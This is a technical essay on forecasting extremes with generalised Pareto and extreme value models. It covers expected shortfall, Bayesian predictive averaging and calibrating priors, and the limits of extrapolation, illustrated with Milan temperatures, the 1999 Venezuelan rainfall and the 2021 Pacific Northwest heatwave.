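McNeil and Frey (1999), in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, describe two objections to value at risk. It does not indicate how large a loss beyond it might be, and the value at risk of a combined portfolio can be higher than the sum of its parts' values at risk. Expected shortfall avoids both problems. The Basel standards for market risk, published by the Bank for International Settlements, require banks that use internal models to calculate expected shortfall at the 97.5th percentile.

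Expected shortfall is much less sensitive to γ at the 97.5th percentile than at the 99.9th. In the example, raising γ from 0.25 to 0.35 with σ fixed at 4 increases expected shortfall by 8% at the 97.5th percentile, from 19.4 to 21.0, and by 33% at the 99.9th, from 50.7 to 67.7.

Like the average excess, expected shortfall is finite only if γ is below 1, whereas quantiles are always finite. With γ = 1 and σ = 4, the 95th percentile of peaks above the extreme threshold would be 4,006, but their mean would be infinite.

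A common shortcut for heavy tails divides the value at risk by 1 − γ. The exact formula, which *Probability equivalent level of Value at Risk and higher-order Expected Shortfalls* (2022) derives for the generalised Pareto model, has an extra term:

expected shortfall = (value at risk)/(1 − γ) + (σ − γt_I)/(1 − γ)

The extra term is constant, so it becomes negligible only when the value at risk is very large. McNeil and Frey fitted the model to standardised losses on the Standard & Poor's index, with γ = 0.224. The ratio of expected shortfall to value at risk was 1.52 at the 95% level and 1.39 at the 99.5% level. The shortcut gives a ratio of 1.29, so it would have understated the expected shortfall at both levels.

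The corresponding shortcut for short tails sets expected shortfall equal to value at risk, which can be even less helpful. For Milan's days above 34°C, it would give an average temperature of 34°C, whereas the fitted model gives 35.2°C.

A forecaster can also estimate expected shortfall by adding (t_E − t_I)/(1 − γ) to the average of the observed peaks, because under the model, raising the threshold by one unit raises the mean peak by 1/(1 − γ) units. *Corrected inference about the extreme Expected Shortfall* (Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve, 2025) studies this estimator and the fully model-based one for every γ below 1, and shows that the observed average becomes unreliable when γ is above 1/2. At γ = 0.75, for example, halving the average's typical error at a given threshold takes about 16 times as many exceedances.

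### Joining the tail to ordinary values

The forecasts so far apply only if an observation exceeds a threshold. Multiplying the fitted tail by k/n, as in the return-level calculation, extends them to any future observation. For y above t_I, the probability that it is at most y is

F(y) = 1 − (k/n)(1 − H(y − t_I))

where H is the fitted distribution of the excesses. In the example with γ = 0.25, the chance of exceeding 50 is 0.05 × 3.5^(−4) = 0.00033, or one in 3,000. Starting from the extreme threshold gives the same answer, because 0.1% of observations exceed 36.5 and a third of those also exceed 50.

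Below t_I, there is enough data to use the empirical distribution. McNeil and Frey use it for daily returns, after adjusting them for changing volatility, and fit separate generalised Pareto distributions to large losses and large gains. They then simulate from the combined distribution.

1. Draw one of the past values at random.
2. If it is above the upper threshold, replace it with the threshold plus a random excess from the fitted upper tail.
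3. If it is below the lower threshold, do the same with the lower tail.
4. Otherwise, keep the value.

Fitting the two tails separately matters because they can differ greatly. In the example, γ is 0.224 for losses and −0.096 for gains. Under these fits, a loss of more than four standard deviations occurs about one day in 270 and a gain that large about one day in 7,400, so a symmetric distribution could not match both tails.

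A smooth model for ordinary values can replace the empirical distribution, but it should not determine the tail. Belzile and Davison describe two ways to join such a model to a generalised Pareto tail. The first takes the probability of exceeding the threshold from the model for ordinary values. The second, which they prefer unless that model fits well, estimates the probability separately. In the example, an exponential distribution with mean 3 for the ordinary values would give a 3.6% chance of exceeding the threshold of 10, but 5% of the observations exceed it. The first approach would therefore make every tail probability 29% too low.

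The joined density usually jumps at the threshold. Some models remove the jump by requiring the two densities to match there. The density just above the threshold is (k/n)/σ, so for a given k/n, the ordinary values then determine σ. Belzile and Davison warn that a bad fit on either side of the threshold can then lead to poor quantile estimates.

Frigessi, Haug and Rue proposed blending the two densities gradually, giving the tail more weight as the level rises. When Belzile and Davison tried this on the Padova rainfall, the estimate of γ was a reasonable 0.06, but the tail component had half the weight even at the smallest rainfall totals, so ordinary wet days probably influenced it. For forecasting extremes, a jump in the density at the threshold seems a smaller problem than a tail that depends on ordinary values.

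### Tail equivalence

A small Hellinger distance does not rule out large relative errors in the far tail, as in the example with the normal distribution. These errors can be far larger when the forecast misses a heavy tail. Suppose a forecaster uses an exponential distribution with σ = 4 for the excesses. 99.9% of excesses do follow it, but the other 0.1% follow a generalised Pareto distribution with the same scale and γ = 1. The Hellinger distance between the forecast and the truth is at most 0.032, and their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001.

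The forecast probability of an excess above 80 is about two in a billion, but the true probability is about one in 21,000, which is 23,000 times higher. A sample of 150 excesses would probably not show the problem, since it has an 86% chance of containing none from the heavy-tailed component.

Forecasters of extremes therefore also need to control the ratio of the two probabilities. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) gives the classical definition, in which two distributions are tail equivalent if they have the same upper end and the ratio of their exceedance probabilities approaches a positive, finite number. Mixing even a tiny share of a heavier-tailed distribution into one of them breaks this equivalence, because the heavier tail eventually dominates.

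Padoan and Rizzelli use a stricter version for forecasts, in which the ratio has to approach 1. Take the level that a peak above t_I truly exceeds with probability τ*. The forecast is tail equivalent if

(forecast probability of exceeding that level)/τ* → 1

in probability as the sample grows, where τ* may shrink at the same time. Multiplying both probabilities by k/n gives the same condition for the joined distribution F.

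Plug-in forecasts provably have this property under the second-order condition, with suitable estimators and a suitable k, as long as the forecaster does not extrapolate too far. For a heavy tail, this means that log(1/τ*) must become small compared with √k.

In the worked example, √k is 12.2 and log(1/τ*) is 3.9. If the true γ is 0.25 and the forecaster uses 0.35 with σ = 4, the forecast probability of a peak above 36.5 is 0.032 instead of 0.02, or 1.6 times the true value. For the level that one observation in a million exceeds, log(1/τ*) is 10.8, nearly as large as √k, and the same error in γ makes the forecast probability about nine times the true value.

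## How should uncertainty about the tail index enter the forecast?

Plug-in forecasts ignore the error in the estimated tail index and scale, so they make extreme events look rarer than they are. The usual remedy is Bayesian averaging. Both the problem and the remedy can be calculated exactly for the exponential distribution, where γ is known to be zero and only the scale σ is uncertain.

### Why plug-in forecasts understate risk

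Suppose a forecaster has k = 20 excesses from an exponential distribution, with sum S. The maximum likelihood estimate of the scale σ is their average, S/20. The plug-in forecast for the level that one excess in 1,000 should pass is log(1000) ≈ 6.908 times this average.

The true probability that a new excess passes this level is exp(−6.908 × S/(20σ)), which depends on the sample. If the average excess happens to be 20% too low, about one standard error, the probability is 0.40% instead of 0.1%. If it is 20% too high, the probability is 0.025%. The low estimate adds 0.30 percentage points and the high one removes only 0.075, so the errors do not cancel. Averaging over all possible samples gives

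(1 + 6.908/20)^(−20) ≈ 0.00265

so new excesses pass the level 0.265% of the time, more than two and a half times as often as intended. The same formula gives the true probabilities for other levels and sample sizes.

| Intended probability | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.52% | 0.26% | 0.13% |
| 0.01% | 0.15% | 0.051% | 0.015% |

The relative error is largest for small samples and rare events, which are typical of extreme value analysis. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, give the example of a government with 1,000 independent flood defences, each designed to fail with probability 1% a year. The government should expect ten failures a year, but it would get about 16 if each design level came from a plug-in forecast based on 20 exponential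 observations.

The plug-in level in this example is unbiased, because the sample mean excess has expected value σ. A forecast can therefore use an unbiased level and still be unreliable, meaning that events it gives a 1% probability do not happen 1% of the time.

### Averaging over the scale

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, the weights on the possible parameter values before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, the weights after seeing the data. A common prior for a scale σ is 1/σ, which is uniform on log σ. This prior is improper (its total weight is infinite), but the posterior is a proper probability distribution, proportional to σ^(−k−1) exp(−S/σ).

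Averaging the exponential tail exp(−y/σ) over this posterior gives the posterior predictive tail:

P(next excess > y, given the data) = (1 + y/S)^(−k)

If excesses over the threshold are exponential with mean σ, and σ has an inverse-gamma distribution with shape k and scale S, averaging over σ gives a generalised Pareto distribution with γ = 1/k and scale S/k. This distribution has a heavy tail, even though each exponential distribution has a light tail, because the larger plausible values of σ account for most of the probability at high levels. The positive γ reflects uncertainty about σ and approaches zero as k grows.

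The level with predictive probability α is S(α^(−1/k) − 1). For k = 20 and α = 0.1%, this is 8.25 average excesses, 19% higher than the plug-in level. Averaging exp(−y/σ) over all possible samples, as before, gives the true probability of passing it:

(1 + α^(−1/k) − 1)^(−k) = α

The forecast is therefore exactly reliable over repeated use, for every σ and every sample size, although the level may be too high or too low in a single sample.

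The match is exact because a change of units can turn any exponential distribution into any other. A model whose distributions can all be converted into one another in this way has a right Haar prior. *On predictive probability matching priors* (2008) explains that this prior makes predictive probabilities exact for all forecasts that convert in the same way as the data. For a scale parameter, the prior is 1/σ, which also gives exact forecasts for the generalised Pareto distribution if γ is known.

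### When the tail index is also unknown

Changing the units of measurement changes σ but not γ, so the generalised Pareto distribution with unknown γ has no right Haar prior. *A Noninformative Bayes-like Approach to Probability-Preserving Prediction of Extremes* (2014) investigates whether the exact match can be extended to unknown location, scale and tail index, using methods that depart from ordinary Bayesian rules.

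The ordinary Bayesian calculation still works, although its probabilities are no longer exact. The posterior weight of a pair (γ, σ) is proportional to its prior weight times the product of the generalised Pareto densities of the k excesses. The predictive probability that a new excess is larger than y is the average of (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ), weighted by the posterior. This average has no simple formula, so forecasters usually calculate it by simulation.

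1. Draw a large number of pairs (γ, σ) from the posterior.
2. For each pair, calculate the probability of passing the level of interest.
3. Average these probabilities.

Drawing γ and σ together preserves the negative correlation between them. For a predictive density, the forecaster averages densities in the same way.

Averaging the probabilities differs from averaging the parameters. In the earlier example with 150 exceedances, the estimates were γ = 0.25 and σ = 4, and the standard error of γ was 0.10. A crude posterior might give equal probability to three pairs (γ, σ): (0.15, 4.32), (0.25, 4) and (0.35, 3.68). Their average is the original pair of estimates, so plugging it in gives the same forecast as before.

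| Pair (γ, σ) | Probability of an excess above 74 | Probability of an excess above 269 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.15, 4.32) | 0.021% | 0.00002% |
| (0.25, 4) | 0.100% | 0.0010% |
| (0.35, 3.68) | 0.260% | 0.0085% |
| Average of the three | 0.127% | 0.0032% |

At the lower level, averaging over γ gives a probability about a quarter higher than the plug-in estimate. At the higher level, the averaged probability is more than three times the plug-in estimate, and the heaviest tail contributes nearly 90% of it. Far from the data, the forecast depends mostly on the largest values of γ that are plausible under the posterior.

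If the posterior gives any weight to γ ≥ 1, the predictive distribution has an infinite mean and therefore an infinite expected shortfall, even if the best estimate of γ is 0.25. Padoan and Rizzelli's proof that the Bayesian estimate of expected shortfall is consistent therefore uses a prior that rules out γ ≥ 1 and gives little weight to values just below 1. Predictive quantiles do not need this restriction.

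Predictive likelihood is a frequentist alternative to plugging in estimates. It uses a sufficient statistic, a summary that contains all the sample's information about the parameters, such as S in the exponential example. Padoan and Rizzelli point out that extreme value models have no such summary, which limits the method's use here.

### The main priors

Three common priors for the generalised Pareto distribution all contain the factor 1/σ but weight γ differently. The table gives each prior's weight at several values of γ, relative to its weight at γ = 0.

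| Prior | Formula | γ = −0.4 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on γ | 1/σ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximal data information | exp(−γ)/σ | 1.49 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Jeffreys | 1/[σ(1 + γ)√(1 + 2γ)] | 3.73 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

Jeffreys' prior is the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, so the forecast does not depend on how the model is parameterised. The maximal data information prior gives more weight to parameter values under which a single observation is more informative. Both favour lighter tails than the uniform prior.

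A fourth option is a data-dependent prior for σ. The forecaster takes a standard density, such as a gamma, and rescales it by an estimate of σ from the same data. This is useful because σ changes with the threshold, so a prior fixed in advance could be centred far from the relevant values. But it uses the data twice, which strict Bayesians would object to.

Sweeting and Jewson (2026) show in *The predictive discrepancy* that the prior 1/(σ|γ|) gives an improper posterior. The likelihood stays positive near γ = 0, where the integral of 1/|γ| is infinite, so the posterior cannot be scaled to a total probability of one. The prior therefore cannot be used, although each of its factors gives exact forecasts in a simpler case, 1/σ when γ is known and 1/|γ| when the ratio σ/γ is known.

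### What the large-sample theory guarantees

Dombry and colleagues developed the large-sample theory of Bayesian peaks over threshold for γ > −1/2. Their mild conditions on the prior allow both the improper priors above and data-dependent priors for σ. They proved that the posterior concentrates around the true γ and relative scale, with errors of order 1/√k, and that its shape approaches that of a normal distribution. They also derived the large-sample coverage of credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals, for the parameters and extreme quantiles.

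For forecasts, they proved that the posterior predictive distribution of peaks above the intermediate threshold approaches the true one in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Padoan and Rizzelli extended the result to predictive densities, using the Hellinger distance, and to higher thresholds. Under their conditions, a 95% Bayesian prediction interval contains the next peak above the threshold with probability approaching 95%.

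However, the same result has been proved for plug-in intervals, with an error bound of the same order, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one method over the other. Similarly, both methods become accurate in the exponential example when k is large. The case for averaging therefore depends on how the methods perform with realistic sample sizes.

Averaging forecasts over the posterior does not correct the bias that arises when the true tail is not exactly generalised Pareto, because every parameter pair in the posterior describes a generalised Pareto tail. In large samples the posterior is centred near the maximum likelihood estimate and shares its bias. Credible intervals can then miss the true value too often unless this bias is small compared with the sampling error.

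### Calibrating priors

Jewson and colleagues choose priors by how reliable the resulting forecasts are, and call them calibrating priors. To measure reliability, they simulate thousands of samples from a known distribution, calculate a return level from each, and use the true distribution to find how often new observations would exceed that level.

The first test applied maximum likelihood to samples of 50 annual maxima. The table shows the actual return periods of the estimated levels for the normal distribution and for a generalised extreme value distribution with γ = −0.25.

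| Intended return period | Normal | Generalised extreme value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 40 years | 36 years |
| 100 years | 74 years | 59 years |
| 200 years | 135 years | 89 years |

New observations exceeded the 200-year level estimated with the generalised extreme value distribution 2.24 times as often as they should have. Probability-weighted moments did only slightly better, because they also produce a single estimate that the forecaster treats as exact.

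For the generalised extreme value distribution, Jewson and colleagues compared three Bayesian methods. A prior proportional to 1/σ and uniform in γ worked best, though it was slightly too cautious. Jeffreys' prior did worse than maximum likelihood. The third method averaged over location and scale but fixed γ at its estimate, which still left a large error. The forecast therefore has to account for uncertainty about the tail index as well as the other parameters.

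In tests on generalised Pareto samples of 25, 50 and 100 observations, with γ between 0 and 0.6, the uniform prior was more reliable than maximum likelihood in every case. It was nearly exact with 100 observations but noticeably less accurate with 25. Some of the remaining error may come from the calculation, which replaced the full Bayesian average with a faster approximation whose theory does not strictly cover this distribution.

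*Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025) extends the tests to 18 models and sample sizes from 5 to 200. For a generalised extreme value distribution with γ = 0.3, the level that maximum likelihood gives a 1 in 200 chance of being exceeded has a true chance of about 1 in 100. With the calibrating prior, the true chance is between 1 in 180 and 1 in 190. (The article gives the sample size for these figures as 85 in one place and 50 in another.) With only ten observations, events that maximum likelihood puts at 1 in 500 happen more than 25 times as often as predicted. The calibrating prior is also unreliable for such small samples.

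Accounting for parameter uncertainty can shorten an estimated return period considerably. Jewson and colleagues analysed 122 years of annual maximum temperatures at De Bilt in the Netherlands, allowing for global warming. They estimated the return period of the 2018 heatwave as 90 years using maximum likelihood and 52 years when they averaged over the parameters of the same model. Another passage in the paper gives the second figure as 34 years, but 52 fits better with its statement that return periods are shorter under a normal model, which gave 44 years.

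The uniform prior was originally chosen by trial and error, but Sweeting and Jewson's theory lends it some support. They look for the prior that minimises the overall mismatch between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies, to a first approximation in large samples. For γ > 0, the best prior depends on the estimated γ, but they found a fixed prior that does nearly as well. In the notation used here, that prior is 1/(σ(1 + γ)), which differs from the uniform prior only by the factor 1/(1 + γ) and is close to the maximal data information prior when γ is small. Reliability still worsens at very small probabilities. The theory also does not cover short-tailed data (γ < 0), such as the Milan temperatures.

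### Does the prior determine the answer when k is small?

One objection is that these methods replace an overconfident forecast with an arbitrary one. When there are few exceedances, the data contain little information about γ, so its estimate depends heavily on the prior.

Changing the prior moves the centre of the posterior for γ by roughly the variance of the estimate times the change in the slope of the log prior. Near γ = 0, switching from the uniform prior to Jeffreys' prior lowers γ by about 2/k, where k is the number of exceedances, and raises σ by a fraction of about 2/k. With 20 exceedances, γ falls by about 0.10, and the level that one excess in 1,000 is expected to exceed falls by about 21%. With 200 exceedances, γ falls by about 0.01 and the level by about 2%.

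The objection is justified for k = 20, where two reasonable priors give materially different answers. It weakens quickly as k grows, because the prior's effect on the estimate of γ shrinks like 1/k, while the standard error shrinks only like 1/√k. For the 169 hot days in Milan, switching between the same two priors would change the estimate by about 0.01, compared with a standard error of 0.05. Forecasts of very extreme levels remain sensitive to the prior at larger k, because they depend on the largest plausible values of γ.

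The plug-in forecast puts all the weight on one pair of parameters, which is a much stronger assumption than any of the priors above, and the simulations show that it underestimates the risk. We can also choose among priors by the reliability of their forecasts, without claiming that any of them describes real beliefs, but 25 observations give only weak guidance. Jewson and colleagues found that for some generalised extreme value data, a simpler but incorrect model with an exact prior gave more reliable forecasts than the correct model with a uniform prior on γ.

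Outside information is most valuable when the sample is small. Data from nearby rain gauges or known physical limits may rule out some values of γ, and Jewson and colleagues accept that an informative prior may improve forecasts when the shape is hard to estimate. A forecaster without such information can repeat the calculation with two or three priors. If the answers differ enough to change a decision, the data are not sufficient to choose between them, and the forecast should include the range of answers.

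### Summer temperatures in Milan

Padoan and Rizzelli compared plug-in and Bayesian forecasts on the same 3,140 summer days in Milan. Their Bayesian analysis used a prior for σ that depended on the data and a prior for γ that did not.

| Method | γ | σ | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −0.34 | 1.65 | 38.84°C |
| Probability-weighted moments | −0.29 | 1.59 | 39.46°C |
| Bayesian, posterior mean | −0.31 | 1.63 | 39.46°C |
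| Bayesian, 95% interval | −0.42 to −0.16 | 1.32 to 1.94 | 38.43 to 42.54°C |

All three methods indicate a short tail, and the Bayesian interval for γ excludes zero. But the interval for the upper limit spans four degrees, and most of it lies above the maximum likelihood estimate. The Bayesian forecast can therefore assign a positive probability to a day of 39°C.

The next table shows their 95% prediction intervals for days above 34°C and above three higher thresholds, which are a half, a third and a quarter as far from the upper limit as 34°C is.

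| Distance from upper limit | Maximum likelihood | Probability-weighted moments | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (34°C) | 34.1 to 37.5°C | 34.1 to 37.6°C | 34.1 to 37.6°C |
| Half | 36.4 to 37.9°C | 36.7 to 38.3°C | 36.4 to 39.1°C |
| A third | 37.2 to 38.2°C | 37.6 to 38.7°C | 37.0 to 40.2°C |
| A quarter | 37.6 to 38.4°C | 38.3 to 38.8°C | 37.4 to 41.6°C |

Above 34°C the Bayesian and maximum likelihood methods agree almost exactly, because 169 observations determine this part of the distribution well. At the highest threshold, the Bayesian interval is more than four degrees wide, while the maximum likelihood interval is less than one degree wide.

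The printed maximum likelihood intervals in this comparison seem slightly too short. At the first extrapolated threshold, the rounded estimates give an upper end near 38.2°C instead of 37.9°C, and at the next two they give 38.4 and 38.5°C. The Bayesian intervals also include uncertainty about the threshold itself, because each pair of parameters implies a different upper limit and so a different halfway point. The first extrapolated threshold, for example, has a 95% interval of 36.2 to 38.2°C. The Bayesian interval would probably be narrower for a threshold fixed in degrees.

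Padoan and Rizzelli also compared their forecasts with a peak of 36°C later observed on 12 August 2024. All three methods gave a return level of about 36.8°C for that date. The 95% prediction intervals were 35.6 to 37.9°C for maximum likelihood and 34.6 to 38.9°C for the Bayesian method, so both contained the observed peak.

This is a weak test because the intervals apply only to days above a lower threshold, about 35.5°C under the maximum likelihood fit, and most such days would fall inside them. The return level also seems to be based on the wrong number of days. Under the maximum likelihood fit, 36.8°C is the level exceeded once in 225 observations, and 12 August was the 225th day of 2024. But the data include only days from June to September, and 12 August was the 73rd of those. The level exceeded once in 73 observations is 35.8°C, which is closer to the observed peak.

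### The Venezuelan rainfall of December 1999

Forecasts understated the risk of extreme rainfall on the coast of Venezuela. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, report that simple extreme value methods applied to daily rainfall before 1999 had given no particular cause for concern. In December 1999, more than 410 mm fell in one day, almost three times the previous record.

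In the exponential example, where γ is known, the largest of 20 excesses is on average 3.6 times the scale. If the sample's average excess equals the scale, the plug-in probability of an excess above 10.8 times the scale, three times that expected maximum, is about 1 in 49,000. The posterior predictive probability, which accounts for uncertainty about the scale, is about 1 in 5,600, nearly nine times higher. If γ were also unknown, the difference would usually be greater.

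A companion study of the Venezuelan data, *A Fully Probabilistic Approach to Extreme Rainfall Modeling* (2003), used a Bayesian model that allowed for parameter uncertainty and variation in the process that produces the rain. It gave the 1999 event a sizeable probability and concluded that people could have anticipated such an event within a reasonably short time. Heavy rain on successive days had made the disaster worse, and an analysis of rainfall totals over several days led to similar conclusions.

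The case supports including parameter uncertainty, but it cannot show how much of the improvement that caused, because the new model also described the rainfall process differently. The analysts also knew about the disaster when they built the model. A fairer test would compare forecasts both methods made in advance at many sites, including those where no disaster followed.

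## How far beyond the data can the forecast be trusted?

Forecasts of peaks above an extreme threshold become accurate as the sample grows, provided the forecaster does not extrapolate too far. Padoan and Rizzelli's error bounds show how far the forecaster can extrapolate for each type of tail. Two problems need separate treatment. Later events can exceed the estimated upper limit, and the shape parameter γ can be so high that the forecast has no finite mean.

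### How the error grows

Padoan and Rizzelli compare the forecast density of peaks above the extreme threshold with the true density. In large samples, the Hellinger distance between them is at most of order

√(ε × w)

where ε is slightly larger than 1/√k, the usual size of an estimation error, and w depends on the exceedance ratio τ*.

| Tail | w |
|---|---|
| Heavy (γ > 0) | log(1/τ*) |
| Light (γ = 0) | [log(1/τ*)]² |
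| Short (−1/2 < γ < 0) | (1/τ*)^(−γ) |

The factor w reflects how far an error in γ moves the extreme threshold, relative to the scale of the peaks above it. Suppose the estimate of γ is too high by a small amount d.

With a heavy tail, an error d in the shape parameter multiplies a distant threshold by roughly τ*^(−d), or about 1 + d log(1/τ*). The scale grows in proportion to the threshold, so the error relative to the scale grows only like log(1/τ*). With a light tail, the same error adds about σd[log(1/τ*)]²/2 to the threshold while the scale stays at σ, so the relative error grows like the square of the logarithm. With a short tail, the threshold approaches the upper limit and its error approaches the error in that limit, but the scale shrinks towards zero, so the relative error grows like a power of 1/τ*.

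The next table gives the standard error of the estimated extreme threshold, divided by the scale above that threshold, for a maximum likelihood fit with 150 exceedances. The figures follow from Smith's covariance matrix, assuming that the generalised Pareto model is exact and ignoring the small error in the intermediate threshold.

| γ | Exceeded 3 times per record (τ* = 0.02) | Exceeded once in 3.3 records (τ* = 0.002) | Exceeded once in 33 records (τ* = 0.0002) |
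|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.44 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| −0.34 | 0.38 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

A record length is the length of time the data cover. The type of tail makes little difference to the forecast up to about three record lengths, but at 33 record lengths the forecast is clearly worst for a short tail.

The bound contains a square root because the density of the peaks jumps from zero to its highest value at the threshold. If a forecaster starts an exponential density too high or too low by a fraction d of its scale, the squared Hellinger distance from the true density is 2(1 − exp(−d/2)), or about d when d is small. The distance itself is then about √d, so a displacement of 0.1 gives a distance of 0.31.

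### Coverage of prediction intervals

The same bound applies to Padoan and Rizzelli's prediction intervals, both plug-in and Bayesian. The forecast and true probabilities that an interval contains the next peak differ by an error of order √(ε × w). (For plug-in intervals, the printed conditions require a larger ε than the density result does, but the paper's own example uses the smaller one, so this is probably a misprint.)

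In that example, k is about n^δ, and about k^ζ of the n observations are expected to exceed the extreme threshold, where δ and ζ are between 0 and 1. The coverage error is then at most of order n^(−δζ/4), apart from logarithmic factors. This worst case arises as γ approaches −1/2.

With n = 10,000, δ = 2/3 and ζ = 1/2, there are k = 464 exceedances, and about 22 observations should pass the extreme threshold. The worst-case coverage error is of order 0.46. If the error were actually that large, a 95% interval might contain only 49% of future peaks. Halving the worst-case order would take 4,096 times as many observations. For heavy tails the order is nearer k^(−1/4) = 0.22, although the logarithmic factor raises it to 0.38.

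This threshold is still well within the data. At the level that only one of the 10,000 observations should exceed, the same calculation gives an error bound of 0.53 for a heavy tail and 1.3 for a light one. An error in a probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound for the light tail places no limit on the error.

The true errors may be much smaller than the bounds. For the exponential density shifted by 0.1 of its scale, the Hellinger distance is 0.31, but the probability of any event changes by at most 0.095. The bounds also leave out unknown constants, which could make them larger or smaller. They show that forecasts converge and how quickly extrapolation may outpace the data, but they cannot guarantee that a given forecast is accurate.

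The relative error in the forecast probability of exceeding a single high level has a tighter bound, of order ε × w, without the square root. This bound is 0.14 in the heavy-tailed example with 22 observations above the extreme threshold.

Hall, Peng and Tajvidi (2002), in *Effect of extrapolation on coverage accuracy of prediction intervals*, reached a more optimistic conclusion for heavy tails. They asked, for example, whether ten years of data can support forecasts for the next 20 to 30 years. They showed that forecasters can predict "exponentially far into the future" without serious errors, both when the model is only approximately right, so that extrapolation can magnify its errors, and when the model is correct but the prediction method is approximate. This agrees with the slow growth of w for heavy tails, since log(1/τ*) can stay small compared with √k even when 1/τ* grows faster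 than any power of k. The same reassurance does not extend to light or short tails.

The earlier paper *On prediction intervals based on predictive likelihood or bootstrap methods* found that the coverage error of ordinary prediction intervals is of order 1/n, for both predictive likelihood and plug-in methods. This is much smaller than k^(−1/4), but it is an average over all possible samples, and the interval computed from a single sample may be much less accurate.

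### The heatwave that passed the upper limit

In late June 2021, a heatwave broke temperature records across the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada, in some cities by several degrees. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, studied the highest daily maximum temperature of each year, averaged over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. It reached 39.7°C in 2021, and the previous record was 34.0°C.

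A generalised extreme value distribution, fitted to the years up to 2020 and allowed to shift with global mean temperature, had a tail index of about −0.4. This put the upper limit for the climate of 2021 at 35.5°C, with a two-standard-error margin of 1.3°C. The distribution had described the earlier years very well, but the 2021 heatwave was 4.2°C above the limit.

Philip and colleagues then tried two ways of taking the event into account.

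| Fit | Tail index | Estimated return period of the 2021 event |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to 2020 | about −0.4 | infinite |
| Data up to 2020, upper limit required to exceed 39.7°C | about −0.2 | at least 10,000 years |
| Data including 2021 | between −0.5 and 0 (95% interval) | about 1,000 years |

They used the last of these, with a 95% lower bound of 100 years, but found none of the three fully satisfactory. Team member Geert Jan van Oldenborgh said that the temperatures were "way above the upper bounds" and that the researchers had become less sure that they understood heatwaves (*A Week After the Pacific Northwest Heat Wave*, Inside Climate News).

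A 1,000-year event is less surprising when it could have happened anywhere in the world. Philip and colleagues estimated that the heatwave covered about 1.5% of the global land area, so some 60 separate regions of that size would fit on land. If each had a comparable heatwave once in 1,000 years, there would be one somewhere about every 15 years. This supports the view that the 2021 event was bad luck, but Philip and colleagues could not rule out that unusual interactions in the atmosphere made it different in kind from earlier heatwaves.

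Bercos-Hickey, O'Brien and Wehner (2022), in *Anthropogenic Contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave*, repeated the analysis for individual weather stations and found that most of the 2021 temperatures were above the estimated upper limits. Adding the 2021 values raised the limits but worsened the fit, and the p-values of a goodness-of-fit test fell from generally above 0.2 to below 0.05. They therefore had little confidence in the 1,000-year figure or in statements about climate change based on it. Using weather simulations instead, they estimated that global warming had made the heatwave 0.8 to 1°C hotter.

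Other methods gave very different return periods. *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to temperatures in Portland and found a heavy tail and a return period of 300 to 1,000 years. In *How unexpected was the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave?*, McKinnon and Simpson found that similar anomalies can occur in a large set of climate simulations but are rare. Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, put the return period from those simulations at about 100,000 years. The estimates range from 300 years to infinity, so no single figure is very reliable.

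### Borrowing data from nearby stations

Zhang and colleagues argued that the failure was partly due to analysing stations separately or averaging over a fixed area. Their model allows neighbouring stations to have similar climates and to experience the same heatwaves, and it accounts for drought and large-scale weather patterns. They fitted it to 438 American stations using only data up to 2020. More than 96% of the temperatures in 2021 were below the model's median estimates of the upper limits.

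In *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*, Risser, Zhang and Wehner (2024) extended the test to 7,992 stations around the world. They set aside 1,545 annual maximum temperatures that were at least four standard deviations above what was typical for the station, and fitted four models to the rest. The best model allowed about 70% of the temperatures that the traditional method ruled out.

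At Nanaimo in British Columbia, for example, the probability that the upper limit on temperature was above the 2021 temperature was 0.10 when greenhouse gases were the only explanatory variable. Adding other climate variables lowered it to 0.07, but sharing information between nearby stations raised it to about 1.

These results strongly support using nearby data. However, a model can pass this test if its upper limits are very high, and a model with no upper limit would always pass, so the test cannot show whether the new models give extreme temperatures the right probabilities. The researchers also developed the regional model after the heatwave, so its success there was not a true forecast.

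Another response is to remove the hard limit. *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution* (2024) does this for distributions with negative γ, on the grounds that a sharp limit is unrealistic for most geophysical data and leads to serious underestimates of the chance of new heat records. Averaging over plausible parameters also softens the limit, as in the Milan forecasts. However, *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure* (2026), a study of continental France, interprets the fitted limit as the "maximal possible temperature", though it estimates the limit's uncertainty.

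### Limits from physics

Physics gives an independent estimate of how hot the air near the ground can get. As surface air heats up, it eventually becomes light enough to rise into the middle of the atmosphere, and this convection stops further warming. Zhang and Boos used this idea in 2023 to derive an upper limit for summer temperatures outside the tropics.

Nicolas and Hotz (2025), in *Dry and moist convective upper bounds for near-surface temperatures*, found an inconsistency in that derivation, which had made the limit too high. Under the same hypothesis, they showed that the surface temperature can be at most

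T₅₀₀ + (g/c) × (z₅₀₀ − z_s)

where T₅₀₀ and z₅₀₀ are the temperature and height at which the air pressure is 500 hectopascals, z_s is the height of the ground, g is the acceleration due to gravity and c is the heat capacity of air. The ratio g/c is about 9.8°C per kilometre, the rate at which dry air cools as it rises. If the air is −8°C at a height of 5.8 km, for example, the limit at sea level is about 49°C. A more exact version of the formula is on average 1.7°C higher.

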